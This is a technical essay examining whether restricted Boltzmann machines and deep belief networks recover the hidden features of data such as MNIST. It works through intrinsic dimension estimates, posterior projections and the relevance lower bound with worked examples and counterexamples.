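# Whether learned representations recover the hidden features of their data

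## Hidden features, stochastic models and the question of recovery

A generative model is a statistical model fitted to a collection of data so that it can produce new examples of the same kind. Many generative models contain hidden units, which are variables that do not appear in the data and whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. The data usually vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. Photographs of one face, for example, differ mainly in expression, angle and light, however many pixels they have. Researchers can therefore ask whether the hidden units of a well-fitted model come to match the ways in which the data vary. The more closely they match, the more researchers can learn about the source of the data by looking inside the model.

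MNIST is a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel holds a grey level from 0 to 255. Almost every way of filling in such a grid gives static. Digits occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, because a hand with a pen can vary its output in only so many ways. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the dataset has an intrinsic dimension of about 13, meaning that 13 is the smallest number of coordinates that describe its points without significant loss. If this is right, 13 well-chosen numbers per image could replace the 784 pixel values, though nobody knows what those numbers are.

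Their method, TwoNN, uses only the distances between images. For each image, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the most similar other image and r₂ is the distance to the next most similar. If the points lie on a d-dimensional surface and their density hardly changes from one neighbour to the next, the ratio follows the probability density d·μ^−(d+1). The median ratio is then 2^(1/d), which is 2 for points along a line and about 1.05 in 13 dimensions, where near neighbours are all about equally far away. The maximum-likelihood estimate of d from N images is N divided by the sum of the logarithms of their ratios.

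The figure of 13 is uncertain, since other estimates vary widely. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, compared eight methods on images of the digit 1 alone and reported values from about 8 to about 85. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) gives a range of 13 to 31 for single digits, using four methods of the same family as TwoNN. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses an estimator built on a diffusion model and reports about 97 for the dataset, while *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites accurate reconstructions of the digits from only five numbers. Part of the spread comes from noise, which raised the estimates of every method Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tried on artificial data.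 All of these values are far below 784, so it seems safe to conclude that the intrinsic dimension is too.

The estimated dimension also doesn't measure how many causes produced the data. Ansuini and colleagues added a random brightness shift to each image, the same for all its pixels, and the estimate fell from about 13 to about 3, even though the images now varied in one more way. It fell because the shift was so large that brightness dominated the distances between images.

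### A distribution, its coordinates and a model

The images are drawn from an unknown data distribution p*(x), the probability that the process of writing and scanning digits produces the image x. Duranthon, Marsili and Xie (2019), in *Maximal Relevance and Optimal Learning Machines*, infer from the low intrinsic dimension that there should be a set of coordinates φ*(x), one for each intrinsic dimension, that describes the relevant variation in the data. They call these coordinates hidden features; other writers call them latent features or latent factors. Two images with nearly the same φ*(x) are statistically interchangeable, and images that differ in a relevant way have different values of φ*(x).

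A dimension estimate does not quite support this inference. A surface has dimension d if d coordinates are enough to describe it near each point, but the same set of coordinates may not work everywhere. On a sphere, for example, latitude and longitude fail at the poles. The idea that a single list of thirteen features can describe a dataset containing both 1s and 8s is therefore a convenient assumption.

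A stochastic model imitates p*(x) in two draws. It first draws a hidden state s, a configuration of its hidden units, from a distribution p(s). It then draws data from p(x|s), the distribution of x given that state. Summing over hidden states gives the probability of x under the model:

p(x) = Σₛ p(x|s) p(s)

Suppose a model has one hidden unit, s, which is on with probability 0.3, and one pixel, x, which is black with probability 0.9 when the unit is on and 0.2 when it is off. The pixel is black with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Training adjusts p(s) and p(x|s) together until p(x) comes as close as possible to the data. The resulting p(s) is the model's internal representation.

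### Restricted Boltzmann machines and deep belief networks

Much of the experimental work on the question uses the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a stochastic network with one visible layer, which holds the data, one hidden layer, and no connections within a layer. With binary units xᵢ and sⱼ, its joint distribution is

p(x,s) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼsⱼ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼsⱼ )

The biases aᵢ and bⱼ set how readily each unit turns on by itself. A positive weight wᵢⱼ makes pixel i and hidden unit j tend to be on together. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

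Because no links run within a layer, the hidden units are independent of one another given x. Unit j turns on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−bⱼ − Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ)). The same holds for the pixels given s. To sample from an RBM, one alternates between drawing all the hidden units from the pixels and drawing all the pixels from the hidden units. Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the first step as a stochastic extraction of features and the second as a stochastic reconstruction of the data.

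Training raises the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training images. Each update changes a weight by a small multiple of the difference between two averages of the product xᵢsⱼ, one with x taken from the data and one with the network running freely. The free-running average takes a lot of computation because the back-and-forth sampling may need many cycles to settle. Contrastive divergence is a shortcut that starts from a training image and runs only a few cycles. Its persistent variant continues the same chain of samples from one update to the next.

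Z is also hard to compute. For any one hidden state, the sum over all images has a closed form, but the sum over hidden states has 2ⁿ terms for n hidden units, which is about a million for n = 20 and more than 10²¹ for n = 70. Exact values of p(s) are therefore feasible only for small machines, which require small images. Duranthon and colleagues merge the MNIST pixels into 2 × 2 cells, switch a cell on if its four grey levels add up to more than 400, and discard the outermost rows and columns, leaving 12 × 12 = 144 binary pixels. This reduction may not preserve the thirteen dimensions. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, resizing MNIST to 12 × 12 lowered the estimated dimension from about 97 to about 30.

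A deep belief network is a stack of RBMs, usually trained one at a time from the bottom up. The first RBM is trained on the data, and each later one is trained on the hidden states that the RBM below it assigns to its own training data. To generate an image, one alternately samples the two layers of the top RBM for a while, then passes its state down through the layers below. In *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference*, a review of this line of work, Marsili and Roudi (2022) use s for the state of any one hidden layer. Each layer has its own p(s), and one layer may track the hidden features better than another.

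### Four terms

The arguments about recovery rest on four notions from information theory and statistics.

Entropy, H[X] = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures how uncertain X is, and equals the average length of the best code for it. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a two-headed coin has zero entropy. Mutual information, I(X,Y) = H[X] − H[X|Y], is the average drop in uncertainty about X from learning Y. Learning whether a fair die came up odd or even cuts the entropy of the face from log 6 to log 3, so the mutual information between the face and its parity is log 2 nats.

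The data processing inequality states that no processing step can add information about the source. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X,Z) ≤ I(X,Y); a photocopy of a letter can reveal no more about its writer than the letter does. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything a state or a sample reveals about some specified quantity. For ten independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias, and the order of the tosses adds nothing. The quantity has to be specified because the same number would be a poor summary of, for example, how often heads and tails alternated.

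### The claim

Duranthon and colleagues write that a learning machine that correctly captures the structure of its data "must extract features φ that approximate well the hidden features". The extracted features are a function φ(s) of the hidden state s. Averaged over the hidden states that the model assigns to a data point x, φ(s) should be close to the hidden features φ*(x). They give no proof of this claim, but use it as a premise in deriving a result about how much information a representation holds.

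Whether a model fits its data and whether it recovers the hidden features are better treated as separate questions. The model fits if p(x) matches p*(x). Researchers can study this with data alone, by checking how probable the model makes images that were not in its training set or by looking at its samples. The model recovers the hidden features if some function of s matches φ*(x). Testing this directly requires knowing φ*(x), and nobody knows it for MNIST.

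A model can fit the data perfectly without recovering its hidden features. If p(x|s) equals the data distribution p*(x) for every hidden state s, then the sum over hidden states is exactly p*(x), and the fit is perfect. But the hidden state is then independent of the data, so no function of s can track anything about an image.

In an RBM, by contrast, the pixels are independent given the hidden state s, so the model can reproduce dependence between pixels only through its hidden layer. If its samples look like digits, the hidden state must therefore carry the structure of digits in some form. This is probably the best reason to take the claim seriously for RBMs in particular.

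Cocco and colleagues trained an RBM on full-sized MNIST images, with 400 hidden units that take continuous values of zero or more. Its samples looked like real digits. Each hidden unit responded to a stroke, a small piece of a digit, and a typical image strongly activated about 20 of them. Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, but they do not look much like thirteen coordinates. If one of the true coordinates were the slant of the whole digit, changing it would alter many strokes at once, and someone reading the hidden layer would have to work out the slant from all of them. Good samples cannot establish whether the hidden layer represents the slant, because models that fit equally well can have different features.

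Many practitioners would not mind if a model failed to recover the hidden features. Marsili and Roudi themselves remark that machine learning researchers no longer presume that their models have anything to do with a "true" model, and value them for capturing statistical dependencies and generalising. On that view, a model only needs to fit well. The 2019 claim is bolder, since it holds that a model that fits well will recover the hidden features as a result.

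Duranthon and colleagues call the hidden features an unknown theoretical construct that represents statistically significant patterns in the dataset. For MNIST, the generative process is itself an abstraction of people writing digits, and they warn that the features need not correspond to anything meaningful, even to which digit an image shows. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers restricted to features that seem reasonable to people generalised worse than classifiers that used everything, including patterns that look like noise. Marsili and Roudi give the example of a set of photographs in which dogs are outdoors more often than cats. The background is then a relevant feature for telling them apart, whatever features a person would prefer the machine to use.

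So whether a hidden unit responds to something recognisable or to apparent noise is only weak evidence about recovery. Better evidence requires data whose coordinates are known independently. Sometimes these coordinates are physical. Cocco and colleagues use an estimate that muscle positions account for about 50 degrees of freedom in million-pixel photographs of one person's face, although in 2017 they knew of no good general method for reading those positions off an image. A cleaner case is a set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face in Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's comparison. Two numbers give the position of the camera and one gives the lighting, so the expected dimension is three. TwoNN estimated 3.5 and another method nearly 26. With pictures like these, a researcher can check whether a model's hidden states match the camera angles.

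## How a hidden state is projected onto a feature

Nobody can compare the extracted features φ(s) with the hidden features φ*(x) directly, because an image does not fix a hidden state. A stochastic model allows many states for the same image, some more probable than others. Duranthon and colleagues get round this by averaging. They define the projection of φ as

⟨φ|x⟩ = Σₛ φ(s) p(s|x)

In these terms, their claim is that a well-trained machine has some φ whose projection is close to φ*(x).

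For an image x, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each hidden state s, p(s|x) = p(x|s)p(s)/p(x), where every term on the right-hand side comes from the trained model. The function φ assigns a number to each hidden state, for example 1 if a certain unit is on and 0 if it is off. Each number is multiplied by the posterior probability of its state, and the products are added up. Because the sum runs over all hidden states, the result depends only on x. Since φ*(x) also depends only on x, a researcher can plot one against the other image by image. When φ has several components, the same sum applies to each.

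### Three pixels and one hidden bit

Suppose a fair coin decides a hidden bit s, and each of three pixels independently copies the bit correctly with probability 0.9. A model has learned this process exactly, and the researcher chooses φ(s) = s. Take the image (1,1,0), with two black pixels and one white. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if s = 1, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if s = 0. The two values of s have equal prior probability, so p(s=1|x) = 0.081/0.090 = 0.9. The state s = 0 adds nothing to the sum because φ(0) = 0, so the projection is 0.9. For (1,1,1), the two probabilities are 0.729 and 0.001, and the projection is 0.729/0.730, or about 0.9986.

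| Black pixels | Share of images | Projection of φ(s) = s | Most likely bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.5% | 0.9986 | 1 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.5% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 36.5% | 0.0014 | 0 |

The sum uses the model's own probabilities. If training had gone slightly wrong and produced a model in which each pixel copies the bit with probability 0.8, the image (1,1,0) would project to 0.8.

An RBM with a single hidden unit can represent this process exactly. The projection of one hidden unit, φ(s) = sⱼ, is the probability that the unit turns on, because the average of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The previous section gave this probability as 1/(1 + exp(−bⱼ − Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ)), which is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, applied to the unit's weighted input plus its bias. In the example, each weight is 2 log 9, about 4.39, the hidden unit's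 bias is −3 log 9, about −6.59, and each pixel's bias is −log 9, about −2.20. With two black pixels, the weighted input plus bias is 2 × 2 log 9 − 3 log 9 = log 9, about 2.20, and the sigmoid of log 9 is 0.9, as before.

Other simple choices of φ are nearly as easy in an RBM. A weighted sum of hidden units projects to the same weighted sum of their sigmoids. The product of two units, which is 1 only when both are on, projects to the product of their sigmoids, because the units are independent given the image. None of these projections requires the constant Z, which makes p(s) hard to compute in large machines. A φ that depends on all the units in some complicated way requires a sum over 2ⁿ states, but one can approximate it by averaging φ over hidden states drawn from p(s|x).

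The labels of hidden states are arbitrary, and renaming the states leaves the projection unchanged as long as φ changes to match. Suppose the bit's old state 1 becomes 0 and its old state 0 becomes 1. Given the image (1,1,0), the state labelled 0 now has a probability of 0.9. With φ(s) = s, the projection would drop to 0.1. With φ(s) = 1 − s, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as before. In the RBM, the swap reverses the sign of the unit's weights and bias and adds the old weights to the pixels' biases, which go from −2.20 to 2.20. The new machine gives every image the same probability as the old one, so training does not favor either. The same is true of any other renaming of hidden states. It therefore makes little sense to match unit 7 in one trained machine with unit 7 in another, but one can always compare the machines' projections.

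### What the average leaves out

Even a perfect model cannot always recover the bit from the image. The image (1,1,0) comes from a bit of 0 one time in ten, and no function of the image can identify those cases. The projection of φ(s) = s is the posterior mean of the bit, which has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate made from the image. Here the error averages about 0.025, compared with 0.25 for always guessing one half. The bit itself therefore seems not to be a hidden feature, since φ*(x) is by definition a function of x. This means that recovering the coordinates of noisy data achieves less than recovering the causes that produced the data.

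A mean also hides how the probability is spread. For example, a hidden state might record the slant of a digit as −1 for left, 0 for upright and 1 for right, with φ(s) equal to the slant. A clearly upright digit projects to 0, but so does a smudged digit for which the model gives left and right a probability of one half each. When the projection matches the true slant on upright digits, some of the matches may therefore come from images where the model splits its probability between left and right.

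The projection also depends on the scale used for the feature. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between a loop of width 1 and a loop of width 3. The mean width is 2, but the mean squared width is 5, not 4. Although width and squared width are equally good coordinates for a loop, projecting the squared width is not the same as projecting the width and squaring the result. The two agree only when the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one value.

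Projecting more functions can recover the lost information. The projection of φ² minus the square of the projection of φ is the variance of the feature given the image, which is 0 for the upright digit and 1 for the smudged one. Projecting an indicator function for every hidden state, equal to 1 on that state and 0 elsewhere, gives the entire posterior distribution. A belief state, the list of probabilities an ideal observer assigns to a process's hidden states, has this form.

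### Averaging against the most likely state

Many researchers use a single hidden state for each input instead of the average. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) lists the usual options for variational autoencoders, generative models in which a second network, the encoder, approximates the posterior. One can draw a state at random from the encoder's distribution, take the most likely state, or summarize the whole distribution. The projection is a summary of this kind, and computing it with an encoder introduces the encoder's errors.

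The physics literature on RBMs commonly uses the most likely state. Marsili and Roudi call it the clamped state, since one holds the visible units at the input and looks for the hidden state that maximises p(x,s). This is easy to find with binary hidden units, because a unit is on exactly when its sigmoid exceeds 0.5. In the three-pixel example this is a majority vote, so (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) both get a 1, even though the unit's probability of being on is 0.9 for the first and 0.9986 for the second. The vote is wrong for 2.8% of images. Its squared error is 0.028, slightly worse than the average's 0.025.

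The most likely value of a hidden unit can differ from its posterior mean even when only the state is uncertain. In the machine that Cocco and colleagues trained, the most likely value is the unit's weighted input minus a threshold, or zero if that is negative. When the input equals the threshold, the most likely value is 0, but the posterior is half of a bell curve with a mean of about 0.8.

Clamping can do more harm when the input is weak evidence. In the previous section's one-pixel model, the unit is on with probability 0.3, and the pixel is black with probability 0.9 if the unit is on and 0.2 if it is off. A black pixel projects to 0.66 and a white one to 0.05. Averaged over images, the projection is 0.3, the true frequency of the unit. The clamped state is on for every black pixel, which is 41% of the time. If the unit were on with probability 0.1 instead, the clamped state would be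 off for both colours, so nothing computed from it could distinguish the colours. The projection would still be 0.33 for black and 0.01 for white.

Marsili and Roudi compare the distribution of clamped states over the data with the distribution p(s) that the machine uses to generate images. They call agreement between the two "morally equivalent" to the machine approximating the data well. In the one-pixel model, the two distributions differ (41% against 30%) even though the fit is perfect. The equivalence presumably holds only when each image can be matched almost unambiguously to one hidden state.

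Evidence suggests that in trained machines the input often nearly determines the hidden state. In *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning*, Song, Marsili and Jo (2017) trained a deep belief network on MNIST, with ten hidden layers that shrink from 500 units to 5. They clamped every layer to make their results reproducible. They report that after training, most units had probabilities near 0 or 1, so clamping differed little from drawing at random. Before training, many probabilities were near 0.5, and clamping sometimes changed the statistics. Duranthon and colleagues also found that p(s|x) was sharply peaked late in the training of their RBMs, and used this to justify clamping.

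When the posterior is concentrated on one state s′, the projection is close to φ(s′). The gap is at most the total probability of the other states times the difference between the largest and smallest values of φ. But the posterior over a whole layer can be spread across many states even when each unit is almost certain. If each of 70 independent units takes its likelier value with probability 0.99, the most likely state of the layer has a probability of only about 0.49. For 500 units it is below 0.01. The projection is still close to φ's value at the clamped state if φ reads one unit or averages many, but it could be far from that value if φ depends on the exact configuration of the layer.

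### When φ may be any function

The claim that a suitable φ exists includes no procedure for finding φ, no measure of how close the projection must be to φ*(x), and almost no restriction on what kind of function φ can be. The last omission is the most serious because, if φ can be any function, it is often easy to show that a suitable one exists, even for a machine that has learned nothing.

Suppose each of the 60,000 MNIST images has its own clamped state. Then φ can be a lookup table that maps each image's state to the value of φ*(x) for that image. The match is perfect, but a table could match random numbers or the order in which the images were stored just as well. The hidden layer only identifies the image, and all the information about the features is in the table.

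Song and colleagues found that the shallow layers of their network gave most training images a distinct state. *A random energy approach to deep learning* (2021) describes the same pattern in shallow layers of deep belief networks, and the opposite extreme in deep layers of untrained ones, where all images share one clamped state. Some φ can fit any target when each image has its own state, but no φ works when all images share one, because it can return only one value. Before training, most layers in Song and colleagues' experiment were near one of these extremes, so a lookup table could succeed on some layers whose weights were still random.

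Even after averaging over hidden states, some choice of φ matches any given targets on N images, provided that none of the N posterior distributions is a weighted combination of the others. Matching the targets means solving N linear equations, one per image, whose unknowns are the values of φ on the 2ⁿ hidden states. Sixteen hidden units already have 65,536 states, more than the 60,000 MNIST training images. When the posteriors overlap heavily, the solution may need very large positive and negative values that nearly cancel, which makes it useless in practice.

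With few hidden states, by contrast, even an unrestricted φ can fail. In the three-pixel example, φ has only two values, φ(0) and φ(1). Its projection must be the same for (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), so it cannot match, for example, whether the first pixel is black. It cannot match the number of black pixels either, because images with two and three black pixels have nearly the same posterior, while images with one and two have very different ones. If a projection did match some feature of this model's images, we would learn something about the model.

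Song and colleagues score a layer by assigning each hidden state the most common digit among its training images, then counting the images that show a different digit. An image that has a state to itself always counts as correct, so a shallow layer can score well without having grouped any images by digit. The score is more informative in the last layer, where five units allow at most 32 states for 60,000 images. Song and colleagues found a large error there.

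One safeguard is to build φ from some images and test it on others. A lookup table fails this test because it has no entries for new states. But a more flexible function that interpolates between states may pass, and recent work on neural networks suggests that it can pass for the wrong reason.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then replace the part of the activations that stands for one variable with its value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be any one-to-one function within each layer, every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. The proof assumes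 that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that each layer can lead to every output, and that the network has enough neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps. The second assumption corresponds to giving each image its own hidden state.

The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, and the map might be impossible to learn from limited data, so experiments tested whether it could be learned. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm had a single inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. In Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, flexible non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on examples not used to fit them. Linear maps approached that level only once the model was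 fully trained.

These networks are deterministic and the test involves interventions, so the result does not transfer directly to the projection of an RBM. But the lesson about freedom of choice seems to carry over. The random network preserved the sentence in its activations, and the map was powerful enough to compute the answer from them. Testing on new examples could not expose this, since the map had learned something that generalises. In practice, though, the maps did not fit every algorithm. In another task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that only copies the first vector before computing the answer. Accuracy stayed near 50% with all their maps, apparently because even the non-linear one was too small.

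The claim about hidden features is therefore meaningful only if φ is restricted. The strictest choice is a single hidden unit. A weighted sum of units is looser but still restrictive. For a layer of 500 units, it has 501 adjustable numbers, and if fitted to random targets on 60,000 images, it would account for less than 1% of their variance. If such a sum closely tracks a real feature, the layer must have done much of the computation needed to extract it. A probe, a simple predictor trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, is a restricted φ of this kind.

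Researchers disagree about how tight the restriction should be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them needlessly restrictive. It cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, whose representations are non-linear, but reports no known example of a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation carries a causal variable. Sutter and colleagues, however, see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If they are right, failing to match a feature with a linear φ would not prove that the model lacks it.

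Duranthon and colleagues place one condition on φ, which is that it should ideally be a sufficient statistic for p(s), so that any two hidden states with the same features are equally probable. This excludes a φ that gives the same features to states of different probability. The lookup table still satisfies the condition, because it gives every state its own value and so no two states have the same features.

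They write that, except in simple cases, it is not clear how to identify the sufficient statistics of p(s), so the extracted features are "hardly accessible in practice, let alone the hidden ones". Marsili and Roudi say the same, but note that the extracted features are accessible in principle because they are functions of a hidden layer that anyone can inspect. Both papers therefore use something that can be calculated from p(s) alone, without choosing a φ.

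## A lower bound on the information a model holds about its features

Relevance measures how widely the probabilities of a machine's hidden states vary. Duranthon and colleagues show that it is a lower bound on the information a hidden state contains about the extracted features, provided that states with the same features have the same probability. If the extracted features also match the hidden features of the data, relevance would be a lower bound on how much the machine has recovered.

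### Energy, resolution and relevance

The energy of a hidden state s is E(s) = −log p(s). The name comes from statistical physics, where high-energy states are improbable. In coding theory, the same quantity is the length of the best codeword for s. A state with probability 1/2 has an energy of 0.69 nats, and a state with probability 1/100 has an energy of 4.61 nats.

The average energy is the entropy H[s], known in this literature as the resolution, because a more detailed representation needs longer codewords. The relevance is the entropy of the energy itself. If W(E) hidden states have energy E, each has probability e^(−E), so the machine is at that energy with probability p(E) = W(E)e^(−E), and

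H[E] = −Σ p(E) log p(E)

Consider two hidden units, each of which is on with probability 0.2, independently of the other.

| Hidden states | Probability of each | Energy (nats) | Probability of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 01, 10 | 0.16 | 1.83 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.04 |

The resolution H[s] is 1.00 nats and the relevance H[E] is 0.78 nats. The difference of 0.22 nats is the remaining uncertainty about the state once its energy is known. Two states are equally likely 32% of the time, which gives 0.32 × log 2 = 0.22. In general, H[s] = H[E] + H[s|E], where H[s|E] is the average of log W(E). Marsili and Roudi treat H[s|E] as noise and H[E] as the informative part of the code length.

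Duranthon and colleagues look at the variation in energy rather than its average because the average depends on how finely someone chooses to describe the data. Variation is also harder to produce by accident, because in a large collection of independent or weakly dependent variables, nearly every outcome that occurs has about the same log-probability (the asymptotic equipartition property). With 1,000 units like the two above, the energy averages 500 nats and its standard deviation is only about 18. Two states with very different energies are unlikely to both be typical of such a simple model, so they infer that the states encode significantly different patterns in the data.

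### From features to energies

The derivation starts from the condition that hidden states with the same features are equally probable, on the ground that they should differ only in irrelevant details. Knowing φ(s) is then enough to know p(s), and therefore E(s), so the energy is a function of the features. Duranthon and colleagues write this as a chain,

s → φ → E

in which E is independent of s once φ is known. The data processing inequality then gives

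I(s,φ) ≥ I(s,E) = H[E]

The equality holds because I(s,E) = H[E] − H[E|s], and a state leaves no doubt about its own energy.

Since φ is a function of s, the left-hand side, I(s,φ), equals H[φ]. The bound then holds because a function of φ cannot have more entropy than φ. For the two units in the table, only two choices of φ meet the condition, apart from relabelling. One gives every state its own value and has an entropy of 1.00. The other counts the units that are on and has an entropy of 0.78, which equals the relevance.

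A φ that records only whether the first unit is on has an entropy of 0.50, which is below the bound. It breaks the condition because it gives 00 and 01 the same value, although one is four times as probable as the other. The bound therefore applies to a complete list of features, not to each feature on it. A researcher who finds a hidden unit that tracks the slant of a digit can learn nothing about that unit from the bound.

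The argument goes back to Cubero, Jo and colleagues (2018), who applied it to samples in *Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations*. They look for features such that the outcomes sharing a feature are as random as possible. Those outcomes must then have occurred equally often, so the entropy of the features is at least the entropy of the frequencies. Treating every outcome as its own feature meets this requirement trivially, so they choose the features with the least entropy, which turn out to be the frequencies themselves.

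With that choice, the relevance of a sample is an upper limit on its useful information, since everything beyond the frequencies counts as noise. Duranthon and colleagues leave φ open, so they get a lower limit from essentially the same inequality. In an example from Cubero and colleagues, one can sort the words "horse", "coyote", "house" and "castle" by meaning, into animals and buildings, or by length. If all four are equally frequent, the frequencies give no reason to prefer either grouping. The difference between an animal and a building is then noise on the 2018 reading, but may be a feature that the bound leaves out on the 2019 reading.

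### How tight the bound is

The numerical tests below are not from Duranthon and colleagues, but they use only their definitions.

Suppose the data have a single hidden feature, a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the machine recovers it perfectly with one hidden unit. The unit's two states each have probability 1/2 and have the same energy, so the relevance is zero. The machine holds log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the feature, but the bound guarantees none of it. If the machine perfectly recovers thirteen such independent bits, it holds 9.0 nats about them, and the relevance is still zero because all 8,192 states are equally probable.

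Duranthon and colleagues state that their result only ensures that machines with high relevance have at least that much information about the features. They add that it does not exclude efficient learning machines with low relevance, and that nothing guarantees that the inequality is tight. The fair bit is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, but it shows that low relevance is not evidence that a machine has failed to recover its features.

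If the bit is on with probability 0.2 instead, its two states have energies of 1.61 and 0.22. The energy then identifies the state, so the relevance equals the resolution, at 0.50 nats, and the bound is tight. With two such bits, 01 and 10 have the same energy, so the relevance is 0.78 nats, the resolution is 1.00, and the bound is loose. With 1,000 such bits, the energy depends only on how many are on, so the relevance is about 4 nats and the resolution about 500. If each bit is a feature, the bound then accounts for less than 1% of the information the machine holds about its features.

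The paper acknowledges that the bound is uninformative for a Gaussian learning machine, in which the hidden and visible units take continuous values and have a joint normal distribution. The machine learns the means and correlations of the data. Training shifts all its energies by the same amount, which changes the resolution but not the shape of p(E), so the relevance stays the same. The paper argues that the machine has learned nothing about the shape of the data distribution, which it assumes to be Gaussian from the outset. Its samples of handwritten digits were also visibly worse than an RBM's. But if the data were Gaussian, the means and correlations would be all there was to learn, and learning them would not change the relevance.

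Real-valued energies cause a different difficulty. If the two bits are on with probabilities 0.20 and 0.21, the states 01 and 10 no longer have exactly the same energy, and the relevance jumps from 0.78 to 1.01. In a trained RBM, practically every state has a unique energy. Taken literally, the condition then means that no two states can share their features, so only a φ as fine as the lookup table of the previous section can satisfy it.

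Duranthon and colleagues avoid the jump by measuring energy to a finite precision Δ, which groups the states into bins of that width. With Δ = 0.5, the relevance of the two unequal bits is 0.79, close to its value for equal ones. The derivation still works if states with the same features always fall into the same bin. But when the bins are narrow and still contain many states, halving Δ adds about 0.69 nats to the relevance, so two machines' relevances are comparable only at the same precision.

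### From extracted features to hidden features

So far the bound concerns only φ, which is a way of labelling the machine's own states. To connect it with the hidden features φ*, Duranthon and colleagues write a second chain:

φ* → x → s → φ

The data x depend on the hidden features φ*, the machine assigns a hidden state s to the data, and the extracted features φ are a function of that state. If x and s are independent given φ, reversing the last step gives φ* → x → φ → s. The data processing inequality then gives I(s,φ*) ≤ I(s,φ). The difference is H[φ|φ*], the uncertainty about the extracted features that remains when the hidden features are known.

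The lower bound requires the assumption that the hidden features cause all the variation in the extracted ones. H[φ|φ*] is then close to zero, φ is approximately a function of φ*, and the machine has about as much information on the hidden features as on the extracted ones. Without this assumption, we know only that the relevance and I(s,φ*) are both at most I(s,φ), so either could be larger. *A simple probabilistic neural network for machine understanding* (Xie and Marsili, 2022) describes the relevance as a lower bound on the information about "the hidden features that the training process extracts", which takes for granted that the hidden and extracted features match.

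Assuming that φ is a function of φ* is weaker than assuming full recovery, since φ could be a very coarse function of φ*. The assumption excludes spurious features, and the bound then implies that the genuine ones amount to at least H[E]. But noise in the data can make the assumption false. In the three-pixel example of the previous section, the bit the machine extracts has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but an image provides only 0.60 nats of information about it. Since φ* is a function of the image, at least 0.09 nats of the variation in the bit cannot come from φ*.

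Duranthon and colleagues present the requirement that x and s be independent given φ as what makes φ a sufficient statistic. Earlier in their argument, though, sufficiency meant only that states with the same φ are equally probable, which is a condition on p(s). Independence is also a condition on the data, because it requires every state with the same φ to generate images with the same probabilities. They do not discuss the objection that follows from this difference.

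In a simple counterexample, the left and right halves of each image are independently either entirely black, with probability 0.2, or entirely white. A model with two hidden units fits these images perfectly if one unit controls each half. If φ is the energy level, which here is equivalent to the number of units that are on, then φ is sufficient for p(s), since 01 and 10 are equally probable. But x and s are not independent given φ, because when exactly one unit is on, the image shows which one. The hidden features φ* are the colours of the two halves, so I(s,φ*) is 1.00 nats, while I(s,φ) is only 0.78. The inequality that was supposed to follow from sufficiency is therefore false.

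The inequality holds again if φ gives each state its own value, but then the bound is loose by 0.22 nats. This tradeoff seems to be general, since a coarse φ brings H[φ] close to the relevance but tends to merge states that generate different data. A φ fine enough to keep those states apart preserves independence but may contain far more information than the relevance guarantees. In an RBM, two hidden states generate the same images only if they send the same total input to every pixel. This practically never happens with real-valued weights, so exact independence again requires a φ that identifies the state. Duranthon and colleagues use the precision Δ to relax the condition on energies, but they do not relax independence in a similar way.

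Neither condition implies the other. If a machine's images don't depend on its hidden state, x and s are independent given any φ, even one that lumps together states with very different probabilities. But for a machine that uses its hidden states to generate data, independence is by far the more demanding condition.

### Two models with the same relevance

An RBM with two hidden units and all its weights set to zero is a simple example of such a useless machine. With hidden biases of −1.39, each hidden unit is on with probability 0.2, and with pixel biases of zero, each pixel is black half the time, so the RBM produces static. Its hidden distribution p(s) is identical to that of the model that draws the black and white halves perfectly, so both have a relevance of 0.78 nats. But the RBM holds no information about the hidden features, while the other model holds 1.00 nats.

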